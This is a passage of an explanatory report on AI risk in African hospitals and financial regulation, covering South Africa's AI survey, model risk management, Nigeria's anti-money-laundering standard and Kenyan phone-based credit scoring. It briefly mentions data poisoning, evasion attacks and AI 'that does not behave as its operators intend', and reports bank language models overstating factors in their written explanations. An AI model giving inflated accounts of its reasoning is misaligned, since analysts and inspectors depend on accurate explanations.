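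On 1 December the NCSC gave a stronger warning after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it advises exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. A test network differs from a hospital's, so the November statement about good practice may still hold. But good practice now means working at a speed that few public hospitals can manage, so those with few staff should put more effort into reducing what can be attacked and recovering quickly.

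### Where a hospital with few staff should start

The hospital's first job is to make a daily backup that an intruder on the network cannot reach, for example on a drive that staff disconnect after each copy. The attack on the NHLS also damaged its backup server. Staff should also practise restoring the data, because an untested backup may be incomplete. With a good daily copy, the hospital should lose at most about a day of records.

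Two-step verification on email, remote access and administrators' accounts should follow within days. It makes a stolen password much less useful, though it would not stop every fraudulent link. Staff can then list the machines reachable from the internet, disconnect those that do not need to be, and turn on automatic updates for ordinary office computers. Updates to medical equipment need the maker's approval. An old X-ray computer that can no longer be updated should go on a separate part of the network, with no email or web browsing.

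The hospital also needs a plan on paper, since staff may be unable to open one on a computer. It should list the tests that continue in an emergency and include blank result forms, phone numbers and an approved way to send results, so that staff do not have to improvise with patients' private information. Practising the plan for a morning once or twice a year would show what is missing.

AI tools need only a few additions to this plan. Somebody on each shift should know how to turn the tool off and what to do without it. A clinician should look at images from outside the hospital before relying on a model's reading of them. A TB clinic should decide in advance which threshold to use when the laboratory can do only some of its tests, since a low threshold may then find fewer cases.

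## South Africa's financial regulators and AI in banks and insurers

South African banks and insurers must follow cybersecurity rules that cover many of the weaknesses the attack on the public laboratories exposed, such as missing security fixes and password-only logins. But few rules cover whether an AI model's answers are right, and two regulators are considering how to address this. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Authority, part of the central bank, oversees whether they are financially sound. The two have surveyed the firms they supervise and, with the central bank, published a discussion paper on 1 December 2026, but they have not yet proposed any requirements.

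### What the survey found

The two authorities ran the voluntary survey from October to December 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector* (Hlophe and Mabetha, 2025) reports that the survey drew about 2,100 responses and that 220 of the firms (10.6%) used AI. The share varied widely between groups.

| Group | Responses | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 21 | 52% |
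| Payment firms | 54 | 50% |
| Pension funds | 22 | 14% |
| Investment firms | 1,107 | 11% |
| Insurers and insurance brokers | 744 | 8% |
| Non-bank lenders | 102 | 8% |

The figure for banks represents 11 of the 21 that answered. South Africa has 67 banks, so the true share could be from 16% to 85%, depending on what the 46 that did not answer do. The country has only 158 registered insurers, so most of the 744 responses behind the 8% figure for insurance presumably came from brokers, and the figure is weak evidence about the companies that price policies and pay claims.

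Banks used conventional AI mainly for chatbots, fraud detection, productivity and product development. Insurers used it to detect fraud, assess claims and improve security, while investment firms used it to do research, manage risk and streamline their work. Firms used or planned to use generative AI mostly for office tasks such as writing up meetings, reviewing documents and drafting marketing material, although some also listed risk scoring.

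When asked about risks, 37% of firms using AI singled out cybersecurity, 25% damage to their reputation, and 24% hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The study's summary ranks data privacy above all three. The two rankings probably come from separate lists of risks, so the safest conclusion is only that firms worried most about data and security.

Mawson (2026) reports in *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules* that fewer than three in ten AI users had board-level oversight of AI or a process for validating models. Nine in ten called data privacy an ethical priority, but only 48% had ethical guidelines. The share with no method for explaining how their models reach decisions is 21% in the study's text but 34% in its chart.

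The published figures on controls may overstate the danger, because they do not separate firms that use AI to decide on loans from those that use it for simpler tasks. A broker that uses AI only to write up meetings has little need for a validation team. The figures also do not measure how often any firm's models were wrong.

Because the firms reported on themselves, they may overstate the quality of their controls, as Hlophe and Mabetha acknowledge. They may also understate how much AI they use, because head office does not always know. Fundi Tshazibana, who heads the Prudential Authority and is a deputy governor of the central bank, said in a speech on 8 May 2026 that teams experiment with AI while their leaders are still discussing strategy (Tshazibana, *Regulation and supervision of the financial sector*, 2026). Firms may also disagree about what counts as AI. The study's definition includes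 systems that follow fixed rules, so one bank might report a 15-year-old fraud filter as AI and another might not.

### Keeping a credit model under control

Financial firms use a standard practice called model risk management to limit the harm from bad models. A firm keeps an inventory of its models, has independent staff validate each one, limits how it is used, monitors its results and withdraws it if it fails.

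Suppose a bank lends R10,000 to each of 10,000 people. It earns R600 on each loan before defaults and loses R6,000 on each default, so it makes money if fewer than 10% default. A machine-learning model predicts that 4% will default, which would leave a profit of R3.6 million.

The bank's inventory lists the person responsible for the model, the model's version, supplier and training data, and every decision that depends on its score. If the bank also uses the score to set overdraft limits, for example, a fault in the model affects both products, and staff need to know that quickly.

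Staff who did not build the model then validate it on loans that were not in its training data. They find that the training data cover only four calm years, so nobody can tell how the model would perform in a recession. They approve it on condition that its owner investigates if actual defaults reach 1.25 times the predicted number, and that the bank stops approving loans automatically if they reach 1.5 times.

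Then interest rates jump and several large employers close. Many defaults take months to appear, so the bank monitors an earlier sign, the number of borrowers who are two payments behind after three months. It finds 175, which is 1.75 times the 100 it expected, so it withdraws the model and returns to an older, simpler scorecard, with staff reviewing each application. The bank can do this only if it has kept the old scorecard in working order.

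By the end of the year, 7% of the borrowers have defaulted and profit has fallen to R1.8 million. Monitoring could not prevent losses on loans already made, but it stopped the bank from making thousands more based on the same bad predictions.

The obvious fix is to multiply every prediction by 1.75, but whether this works depends on which borrowers default. The table shows two ways the same shock could produce 700 defaults.

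| Borrowers | Predicted defaults | If the shock affects everyone equally | If it mostly affects salaried workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 salaried workers | 240 (3%) | 420 (5.25%) | 520 (6.5%) |
| 2,000 market traders | 160 (8%) | 280 (14%) | 180 (9%) |
| All 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 700 (7%) | 700 (7%) |

If the shock affects everyone equally, multiplying the predicted default rates by 1.75 corrects them for both groups, and the bank learns that it now loses money on market traders. But if the shock mostly affects salaried workers, the same multiplication puts the traders' default rate at 14% when it is really 9%. The bank would turn away traders who are still profitable and still underestimate defaults among salaried workers. The validators therefore need to check the model's predictions for each group before the bank uses it again, because the total is the same in both cases.

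Limits also have to suit the size of the lender. A small lender with 200 such loans expects 8 defaults. If borrowers default independently, it would have 12 or more about 11% of the time by chance, which would trigger withdrawal even though nothing had changed. It might need a looser limit, or results pooled over a longer period, but either would make it slower to notice a real problem.

Withdrawing a model can also make sense for one bank but harm the country. Hlophe and Mabetha warn that models trained on past data can amplify booms and slumps, especially when many firms use similar ones. If every bank in the example stopped automatic lending in the same month, some borrowers who could have refinanced their debts would default. Only a regulator can anticipate this, because each bank has information only about its own models.

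The method suits a customer-service chatbot less well, because a bank has no figure like a default rate to check the chatbot's answers against. It would have to sample conversations and ask staff to judge them. The reviewers of AI Consult's advice often disagreed, and a bank's reviewers might too.

### What the existing rules cover

According to Hlophe and Mabetha, the Prudential Authority's standards already require firms to assess and reduce model risk and their dependence on outside suppliers. Several more detailed rules also apply to AI, although regulators did not write them for that purpose.

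South Africa's financial regulators together issue binding rules called joint standards. Joint Standard 1 of 2023, on information technology governance and risk management, took effect in November 2024. Joint Standard 2 of 2024, on cybersecurity, took effect on 1 June 2025. It applies to banks, insurers, retirement funds and investment fund managers, among others, according to de la Harpe's *FSCA publishes final joint standard on cybersecurity and cyber resilience requirements* (2024). Open Security Architecture's *South Africa Joint Standard 2 of 2024* lists 21 requirements, covering subjects such as access control, security fixes, testing, incident response and suppliers. A December 2023 version of the cybersecurity standard made each firm's governing body accountable for compliance and required simulated attacks, according to RegAlert's *Joint Standard on Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience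 Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2023).

Insurers have had to follow a joint standard on outsourcing since 1 December 2024, according to the law firm Webber Wentzel. The Prudential Authority has also introduced standards on cloud computing and on moving data abroad, as Malinga (2026) reports in *Banks face stricter AI scrutiny as regulator sharpens focus*.

The Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), South Africa's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or substantial effect on someone. In Hlophe and Mabetha's example, a bank may automatically approve a loan application, but automatically refusing one requires safeguards such as human review and a way to appeal. The customer must be able to respond to the decision and learn enough about its logic to do so.

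Firms that offer automated financial advice must monitor, review and test their algorithms. This narrower rule comes closest to requiring a check on the model itself. It covers software that recommends investments, for example, but not a model that refuses a loan or rejects an insurance claim.

| Rule | AI failure it covers | AI failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| IT risk standard | The credit model goes offline after a faulty update | The model runs normally but its predictions are wrong |
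| Cybersecurity standard | An intruder changes the model or its training data | A model loses accuracy without any attack |
| Outsourcing and cloud rules | A supplier shuts down or mishandles customers' data | A reliable supplier sells a model that suits South African customers badly |
| POPIA | A machine refuses a loan and the customer cannot object | A machine approves a loan the customer cannot afford |
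| Rules on automated advice | Untested software gives investment advice | Untested software makes credit or claims decisions |

The main gap in the rules concerns a model that gives wrong answers even though nobody has attacked it and it runs as its makers intended. The bank in the example could comply with the IT, cybersecurity and outsourcing rules throughout the crisis. Under POPIA, a market trader whom the bank refused could object, but she could not know that the bank had overestimated the risk for traders in general. Only the broad duty to manage model risk applies directly to this problem, and it leaves most of the detail to the bank.

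Data poisoning is only partly covered. A bank that trains its own model can protect the training data with ordinary security controls, but those controls would not reveal whether a model it bought had been trained on false data. Some attacks, such as fooling a face-matching check with a fake image, do not require breaking in.

Human review is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. POPIA's restriction applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a clerk confirm each refusal. Tshazibana asked whether such reviewers would catch problems or be "just sitting there to keep regulators happy". A regulator could find out by checking how often reviewers overturn the model's decisions and whether they notice errors the bank has planted as a test.

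### A few foreign suppliers

In her speech, Tshazibana listed five kinds of risk from a framework by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. They are dependence on suppliers, cyber risks, model risks, markets that move in step, and AI that does not behave as its operators intend. She began with suppliers, because only a handful of companies have the technology and money to train and run the most advanced models. If many banks use the same model, its failure could affect all of them at once.

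A single bank can plan for this by keeping a second supplier ready. The plan is less reliable if ten banks have chosen the same second supplier and all switch at once, because that supplier may lack the computing capacity. A bank's two suppliers may also rent servers from the same cloud company. The bank might not learn this from its contract, so a regulator would have to collect information from every firm and map the connections.

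Foreign suppliers also decide who gets their products. Tshazibana described how Anthropic gave Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws, only to a few trusted firms and institutions. The restriction keeps the model away from criminals, but a South African bank outside that group has to find its own flaws without it. Reported digital banking fraud in the country had already risen by 86% between 2023 and 2024.

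Banks also struggle to validate what they buy. A bank usually reaches a large language model over the internet. It can test the model on its own cases, such as 500 old complaints from customers, but several things remain out of reach:

- **Training data:** the bank cannot check whether the data included many South African customers, or whether its test cases were among them.
- **Internal parameters:** attacks that need access to these cannot be part of its tests, although an attacker with a stolen copy of the model could use them.
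- **Changes:** the supplier may update the model after the bank has tested it.

Suppliers have reasons to keep some details secret, since criminals could use details of a fraud model to evade it. But Tshazibana insists that the licensed financial firm is responsible for the risks, including for explaining decisions informed by AI. A bank can therefore be responsible for a model it cannot examine. She also identified managing risk from outside models as a weakness in the survey results.

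The bank can narrow the gap through its contract, which could require notice of every update, continued access to the old version while the bank tests the new one, and prompt reports of failures at other customers. A large bank might get these terms, but a small insurer probably would not. The insurer could instead run an open model on its own servers, which would prevent unexpected updates and allow deeper tests, but it would need staff to maintain and secure the model. For high-impact decisions such as credit, a simpler model built in-house may be better, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

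### From a speech to a discussion paper

In May, Tshazibana expected a discussion paper setting out a regulatory approach to appear early in the second half of 2026, and regulatory arrangements to follow, probably by early 2027. In September, the FSCA was holding off on AI rules until the FSB had reported, according to Whitehead (2026) in *FSCA Holds Off on AI Rules Until Global Standards Body Reports*. The discussion paper appeared on 1 December and contains less than Tshazibana had expected. It sets no requirements, proposes no policy and does not state what supervisors expect, according to Tibane and Thovhakale (2026) in *Regulators publish discussion paper on AI in the financial sector*. Firms and the public can comment until 26 February 2027, so binding rules by early 2027 now look unlikely.

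The paper's questions are still useful, because they show which options the authorities are considering:

- Should firms sort their uses of AI into high, medium and low risk?
- Should a named official be accountable, with oversight that depends on the effect on customers and not only on the size of the firm?
- What minimum standards should apply to data quality and checks for bias?
- How should model risk management extend to language models and to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision?
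- Do outsourcing rules deal adequately with AI suppliers, and does the whole sector rely on too few of them?

The authorities have also changed how they describe AI adoption. In May, Tshazibana said the survey showed that AI was "not yet deeply embedded" across South African financial institutions. In December, the FSCA cited the same survey to say that AI is "already embedded in material functions across the financial system". Both descriptions can be true, because few firms reported using AI, but some of those firms used it for fraud detection and credit. The December wording makes a stronger case for regulation, but the data behind it are now two years old and predate most use of AI agents.

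### Principles or AI-specific rules

South Africa's financial regulators generally set principles that apply whatever technology a firm uses. Firms in the survey wanted to keep this approach, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) does too. The South African Insurance Association's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to an FSB consultation, argues that firms should manage AI through their existing systems for risk, security and suppliers instead of creating separate ones.

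These groups have an interest in lighter rules, but the argument has merit. Rules written for the chatbots of 2024 would have barely covered agents that move money. A rule that applies only to "AI" can also lead to disputes over whether an old scorecard counts, although a bad scorecard can harm a borrower just as much. Separate committees could leave a model unchecked if the AI team and the credit risk team each assumed that the other was checking it.

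Principles work less well when firms do not know how much checking is enough. Most AI users in the survey had not set up a validation process, despite their duty to manage model risk. Some did not need one, but a supervisor who finds a lender without one must argue about what the principle requires in that case. A specific rule would be easier to enforce, and small lenders would know what to spend money on.

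In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines under which every financial institution would keep an up-to-date inventory of its AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Higher-rated uses would need stronger testing, human oversight and monitoring. The guidelines also cover AI from outside suppliers. Such guidelines are not law in Singapore, but the regulator can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has published a paper on good practice and areas for improvement, according to Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*.

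The Singaporean approach would suit South Africa if a few steps were binding for decisions that can seriously harm customers, such as refusing credit, pricing insurance or freezing an account. Firms would have to list the models behind these decisions, have them independently validated, set limits in advance and keep a tested fallback. Each firm would choose its own limits, because 1.5 times the predicted defaults might suit a large bank but not a lender with 200 loans. The EU's list of high-risk uses would be a poor list to copy, because it includes the scoring of individual borrowers but not fraud detection.

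The main objection is cost. Independent validation requires people who understand the model but did not build it, and 53% of AI users in the survey named a shortage of skills as a constraint. Small firms could share validators, or a supplier could pay for one validation that many customers used, as long as each customer still tested the model on its own borrowers. Tshazibana acknowledged that the authorities need skilled staff too. Requiring firms to submit validation reports achieves little if nobody at the regulator can judge them.

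National politics gives the financial regulators both the freedom and a reason to act. In July, the government said it would issue guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy (van Rooyen, 2026, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*). By November, officials were still rewriting the national policy while members of Parliament considered a proposal for a separate AI law (TechCentral, 2026, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*). The authorities can issue joint standards without waiting for that law. They could start by asking every bank and insurer to list the AI models it uses in decisions about customers and who supplies each one. This would replace the voluntary survey with a complete count.

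## Nigeria's standard for automated anti-money-laundering systems

Nigeria's central bank has issued binding rules for one use of AI, detecting money laundering, while South Africa's financial regulators are still asking whether AI needs its own rules. Launderers disguise criminal money as legitimate, often by passing it through many accounts. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Issuance of Baseline Standards for Automated Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Solution* (2026) requires firms to have their AI models independently tested every year. But it does not set a minimum share of laundering that a system must catch, and the figures firms must report could improve even if their systems catch less.

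### Who must comply, and when

The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Exposure of Draft Baseline Standards for Automated Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Solutions* (May 2025) proposed giving firms 12 months to comply. The final standard, dated 10 March 2026, gives commercial banks 18 months and other firms 24. According to the law firm Templars, the deadlines are 10 September 2027 and 10 March 2028. All firms had to submit an implementation plan by 10 June 2026.

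The standard is compulsory, unlike an ISO standard. The central bank issued it under powers from two laws, and it covers every institution the central bank regulates, including mobile money operators, money transfer companies and payment firms. The central bank can order a firm to fix its system, and can penalise the firm and the individuals responsible. Every firm needs an automated system, though small firms may use simpler ones.

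That system doesn't have to use AI. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Implementation of the Baseline Standards for Automated AML/CFT/CPF Solutions* (2026), a guidance note issued three weeks later, accepts fixed rules, machine learning or both.

### From new customer to suspicious transaction report

A typical system works in five steps:

1. The firm establishes who the customer is, partly by checking national identity databases, and assigns a risk rating based on details such as occupation, income and location.
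2. The software compares the customer's name with sanctions lists and lists of people in powerful public positions. It has to recognise different spellings, such as Mohammed and Muhammad.
3. It then monitors transactions. A simple rule might flag every cash deposit above a fixed amount. A machine-learning model combines many signals into one score, such as how quickly money leaves an account and how many new recipients it goes to.
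4. A score above the decision threshold produces an alert. An analyst looks at the customer's profile, recent transactions and earlier alerts, and decides whether to close the case or take it further.
5. If the suspicion remains, the firm sends a report to the Nigerian Financial Intelligence Unit, which can pass it to investigators.

According to the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, rules are easy to explain, but they usually check one kind of behaviour at a time and raise many false alarms. A machine-learning model can detect combinations of behaviours. For example, a large deposit may be normal for a car dealer, but it is more suspicious if the account is a week old and the money leaves within minutes.

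### Ninety real cases among 10,089 alerts

Suppose a bank monitors one million transactions, of which 100 are criminal. Its system catches 90% of the criminal ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, and the share of alerts that are correct is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%, or about one in 112.

The system's 99.0% accuracy is misleading, because a system that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of transactions correctly. For half of the alerts to be correct, the bank would have to cut false alarms from 1% of legitimate transactions to about 0.009%.

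In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) assume that an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alert and has six productive hours a day. At that rate, one analyst would need about 560 working days to review the 10,089 alerts, and a team of 50 would need more than 11. If the bank handles a million transactions every day, it would need 560 analysts to keep up.

The delay matters most to customers whose money the bank has blocked. If the bank holds every flagged payment until an analyst reviews it, 111 legitimate payments are stopped for each criminal one, and some customers wait more than two weeks. A market trader could run out of stock in that time. *TRACK* (2026), a study of a detection model, warns of such restrictions on legitimate customers and recommends treating scores as a guide for analysts, not as proof of wrongdoing.

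The Nigerian standard allows a temporary hold on a high-risk transaction pending review. The hold must be proportionate and respect customers' rights, but the standard sets no maximum length for a hold and no procedure for challenging one. A bank could limit the harm to customers by holding only the payments with the highest risk scores and reviewing those first.

### What the standard demands of AI

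Some of the requirements are specific enough for an inspector to check, while others leave the main decision to the firm.

| Subject | What the standard requires | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Independent tests of AI models "at least annually and upon significant change" | The date and who did the tests, but there is no pass mark |
| Bias | Fairness audits and bias tests | Whether they took place, but the standard names no groups or limits |
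| Explanation | "clear, auditable information on the key factors" behind an alert | A sample of alerts |
| Human control | Staff decide what to do about alerts, except for clearly low-risk ones | Four written conditions for automatic closure |
| Audit trail | A tamper-proof record of who did what, and when | The record itself |
| Security | Encryption, restricted access and recovery targets | Whether they exist, but the firm sets the targets |
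| Suppliers | Checks that a supplier can provide audit and validation data | Contracts and test results |

The standard's validation rule is among its strongest. The tester may work for the firm but must have had no part in building the model or running it from day to day. The tests must cover accuracy, drift and bias. However, the list of requirements ends with "where relevant and appropriate to the institution's risk profile", and it is unclear whether this phrase qualifies the whole list or only its last item, human review. A firm could use the wider reading to skip the bias tests.

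The rule on closing alerts automatically is the most precise. Software may close an alert only if:

- the firm's governance committee approved the rule that raised it
- the decision uses both the transaction and up-to-date customer information
- the customer's risk rating is low and has not recently changed
- the customer has no other unresolved alerts or open cases

The firm must also tell the central bank what it automates and limit the share of alerts it closes automatically. It must test past closures to confirm that it did not miss suspicious activity, but a random check can easily fail to find missed cases. Suppose software closes 5,000 of the 10,089 alerts, including ten of the 90 real cases. A random check of 300 closures would have about a 55% chance of finding none of the ten.

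The standard has no comparable list of conditions for holding a customer's payment, so it controls the risk of wrongly clearing a criminal more tightly than the risk of wrongly blocking an honest customer.

The standard's security section mostly lists ordinary IT controls and does not mention data poisoning or evasion attacks. A separate clause directs firms that use AI to follow "ISO 42001 and/or any other such standards". This adds little, because firms can choose another standard and the clause does not require certification. The supplier rules are clearer about responsibility. A firm remains answerable for any system it buys, and the Central Bank of Nigeria does not approve products or recognise suppliers' claims that they are "fully compliant".

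### Better figures with less detection

The plans firms submitted in June had to give current and target values for at least four measures: the number of alerts, the false positive rate, the share of alerts that lead to a report, and the time an investigation takes. None of these measures shows how much laundering the system misses. A bank could improve all four by raising its alert threshold, which would leave analysts with a few obvious cases.

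Nahimana and Gaba compared a simple set of rules with a machine-learning model on about 1.4 million artificial transactions, of which roughly 1,697 were laundering.

| | Rules | Model at a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering transactions caught | 525 | 64 |
| Laundering transactions missed | 1,172 | 1,633 |
| False alerts | 151,939 | 8 |

The model looks far better on every measure in the plan that depends on alerts, but it misses 96% of the laundering. Nahimana and Gaba emphasise that it would cut analysts' work roughly a thousandfold, but most of that reduction comes from the strict threshold.

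The comparison is fairer if the model is allowed to raise more alerts. The 5% of transactions with the highest scores contained 34.2% of the laundering, about 580 cases, so the model could have caught slightly more than the rules with fewer than half as many alerts. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than in the earlier comparison, and the rules were crude and easy to improve on. The highest-scoring 1% contained only 13.9% of the laundering, so the earlier example of a system that catches 90% while flagging about 1% of transactions may be optimistic.

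Firms may also calculate the same measure differently. In the earlier example, the false positive rate is 1% if it means the share of legitimate transactions that the system flags, but 99% if it means the share of alerts that are false. The central bank asks firms to explain their calculations, but it cannot easily compare their results without a common definition.

The standard also tells firms to set limits for missed cases. But the bank in the example clears 989,911 transactions, ten of them criminal, so analysts checking cleared transactions at random would have to review about 99,000 to find each criminal one. Firms could more practically test the system on cases that police or other banks have already uncovered. This would show whether it catches known schemes, but not how many unknown ones it misses.

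### Results from banks and simulations

The best recent evidence from live use comes from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model used there to find money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. In the model's first month, analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, which a team of three could handle. By these figures, the number of confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month.

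All the researchers work for the bank, and the comparison was not a randomised trial. The analysts saw the model's explanation before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree with the model. In tests on past cases, about one known mule in five scored below the threshold. The true share is probably higher, because those tests included only customers the bank had already reviewed.

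OCBC's system also shows why explanations and bias need separate checks. A language model turns the main factors behind each score into a short text. Analysts found the texts useful, but the three language models the bank tried sometimes exaggerated a factor's influence, occasionally tenfold. An inspector in Nigeria should therefore compare a sample of explanations with the underlying calculations.

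Customer age was the most influential factor in OCBC's model, which flagged older people disproportionately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals may find them easier to recruit. A difference between groups is not always unfair. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) notes that part of it may reflect behaviour that banks treat as a legitimate sign of risk. A Nigerian validator could compare false alerts among older and younger customers with similar transactions. If older customers still had more, the bank would need to justify the difference by something other than age.

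A model that detects money laundering depends on its training examples, and nobody has a reliable list of launderers. According to the Dutch Banking Association, banks use substitutes, such as whether they reported or dropped a customer. A model trained on past reports may mainly learn what analysts found suspicious in the past. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study at a Norwegian insurer, adds that court-confirmed cases are rare and that filing reports more efficiently does not necessarily reduce crime.

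A single bank also sees only part of a scheme that moves money between banks. *Project Hertha* (2025), by the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested how much a payment system with a view across banks could help. Using artificial data on 1.8 million accounts, it found that banks working alone identified 44% of criminal accounts. With warnings from the payment system, they found 12% more accounts, which would bring the share to about 49%. For schemes of a kind the model had not seen before, the improvement was 26%. Nigeria's standard makes each firm responsible for its own system, so even full compliance would leave much of this gap.

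### How launderers adapt

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which launderers learn from the accounts that banks freeze. They estimate a bank's threshold for freezing accounts from the least suspicious account it has frozen, then try to stay below that threshold. They can split a large transfer into small ones, change its timing, send it through other accounts, or abandon an account and open a new one. A good system can still make laundering slower and more expensive by forcing launderers to make these changes.

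Suppose a gang loses an account after moving ₦5 million through it in a day, but keeps one that moved ₦3 million. It might then spread ₦15 million over five or more accounts. A model that considers each account separately could miss this. The Nigerian standard requires systems to support network analysis, which might catch it by identifying the same people behind several accounts.

Criminals cause this distribution shift on purpose, and an annual test is too infrequent to catch it in time. A launderer who learns the threshold in February could exploit it until the next validation in December. The standard also requires retesting after a "significant change", but it is unclear whether this includes a change in criminals' behaviour. Testing the model on newly discovered cases every month or quarter would be a better safeguard. Banks must also limit what they tell customers about why they blocked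 a payment, because launderers could use the explanation to avoid detection.

### Is a detailed national standard worth the cost?

The main argument for the standard is that a common minimum makes it harder for launderers to move to whichever firm checks least, especially since the standard covers mobile money operators as well as banks. Ujah (2026) reports in *Nigeria* that Rakiya Yusuf, a director at the central bank, warned in September that a weakness in one bank, payment firm or technology supplier could spread quickly through the financial system. Detailed duties also give compliance officers specific requirements to cite when a board would prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

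Published reactions from industry are mostly favourable but should be read with some caution. TechCabal's *Nigeria's AML reckoning* (2026), a sponsored article, argues that the rules are "not a burden placed on a sector that was thriving without it". THISDAY's *Expert* (2026) reports the view that banks need "AI-native" systems, not just automated ones. The central bank's position is more sensible, because a well-run rule-based system may suit a small lender better than a model it cannot test.

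The strongest objection to the standard is its cost. A small firm must pay for software, links to its customer records, staff training and audits, even if it rarely encounters laundering. If it uses AI, it also needs an independent validator. Firms could spread the cost by sharing systems, which the standard allows if the central bank approves.

Small firms also have too few criminal transactions to measure their systems' detection rates precisely. A firm with 120,000 transactions a year would have 12 criminal ones at the rate in the earlier example. If its system caught nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 43% to 95%. An expert validator could not narrow that range much without data from other firms.

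The other danger, as with ISO/IEC 42001, is that a bank could have perfect records and a poor model. The central bank has tried to prevent this by insisting on evidence of effectiveness, and in September it made the supervision of terrorism financing, including transaction monitoring, a priority (allAfrica's *Nigeria*, 2026). But its inspectors will end up checking documents unless they have a way to measure how well a model detects suspicious transactions.

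The central bank and the Financial Intelligence Unit could build a shared set of test cases from past Nigerian investigations, with the customers' identities removed. Each firm would run the cases through its system and report how many the system caught and how many false alerts it raised per 10,000 ordinary transactions. This would give small firms a usable test and let inspectors compare products. The central bank would have to keep some cases secret from suppliers, as FIND does with its X-rays, and add new ones as launderers change their methods.

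## Phone-based credit scoring in Kenya and the gaming of scores

Borrowers can change their behaviour to raise a credit score, just as money launderers change theirs to keep a risk score low. If someone makes extra calls before applying for a loan, the lender's model may misjudge them, and ordinary security controls would not detect this because the person hasn't forged anything or broken into a system. A field experiment in Kenya measured how much accuracy a scoring rule loses to this kind of gaming, and a rule designed with gaming in mind lost much less. Kenya's central bank licenses digital lenders, but its rules probably don't require them to check for the problem.

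### Scoring people without credit records

A lender cannot look up the repayment history of someone who has never had a formal loan, so many African lenders use other data. The OECD's *Harnessing AI in Finance for Financial Inclusion in Africa* describes a Zambian company that scores people on mobile transactions and other digital traces. It also cites Kifiya, an Ethiopian financial technology company, as reporting that more than 380,000 small businesses in Ethiopia have borrowed a total of $150 million without collateral through AI credit scoring.

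In Kenya, 256 licensed digital credit providers have made 8.37 million loans worth over 150 billion shillings, according to Kevin Mutiso's opinion article *Kenya* (allAfrica, 2026). The average loan was about 18,000 shillings, or $140.

A typical lender's app collects data on how the applicant uses the phone, such as calls, texts, apps and battery charging. Software turns the data into numbers, such as calls made per week. The lender has already trained a model on past borrowers whose repayment it knows, and the model gives each number a weight. In the simplest version,

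score = α + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …,

where each *x* is a behaviour, each β is its weight and α is a constant. The lender approves applicants above a decision threshold, and may offer larger loans to those with higher scores.

The weights reflect correlations. In the Kenyan experiment, people with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts, but making more calls does not make anyone richer. Once people learn that calls raise the score, those who want money will make more of them, and the number of calls will predict income less well. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

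*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Ordinary customers respond to scores too. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. Those savings might also help them repay, so changing behaviour to qualify for a loan doesn't always make the score less accurate.

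### Why a robust rule gives less weight to cheap behaviour

Björkegren and colleagues assume that people weigh the reward for changing their behaviour against the trouble it takes. Suppose an applicant normally does *x*₀ of something and gains β for each unit. Moving to *x* costs *c*/2 times the squared change, so the applicant chooses *x* to maximise

β*x* − (*c*/2)(*x* − *x*₀)².

One more unit brings in β and costs *c*(*x* − *x*₀). The applicant stops when the two are equal, which gives

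*x* − *x*₀ = β/*c*, and a rise in the score of β × β/*c* = β²/*c*.

With β = 2 and *c* = 4, the applicant changes the behaviour by 0.5 units and gains 1 point. Subtracting 0.5 for the effort leaves a net gain of 0.5 points.

If everyone had the same *c*, this would do no harm, because all scores would rise by 1 point and the lender could subtract it. But some people find gaming easier than others. Someone with *c* = 1 would move by 2 units and gain 4 points, ending up 3 points ahead of someone equally likely to repay who gained only 1.

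If the lender halves the weight to β = 1, the two applicants gain 0.25 and 1 point, and the gap shrinks to 0.75. This halves the useful information in the score but cuts the distortion to a quarter, so some reduction is worthwhile.

How much depends on the costs. Suppose half of the applicants have *c* = 4 and half have *c* = 1, and these costs are unrelated to whether they repay. Suppose too that normal behaviour has a variance of 1, and that a weight of 2 would be most accurate if nobody gamed the score. Once the lender has subtracted the average rise, the average squared error due to the weight is

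(2 − β)² + β⁴*s*²,

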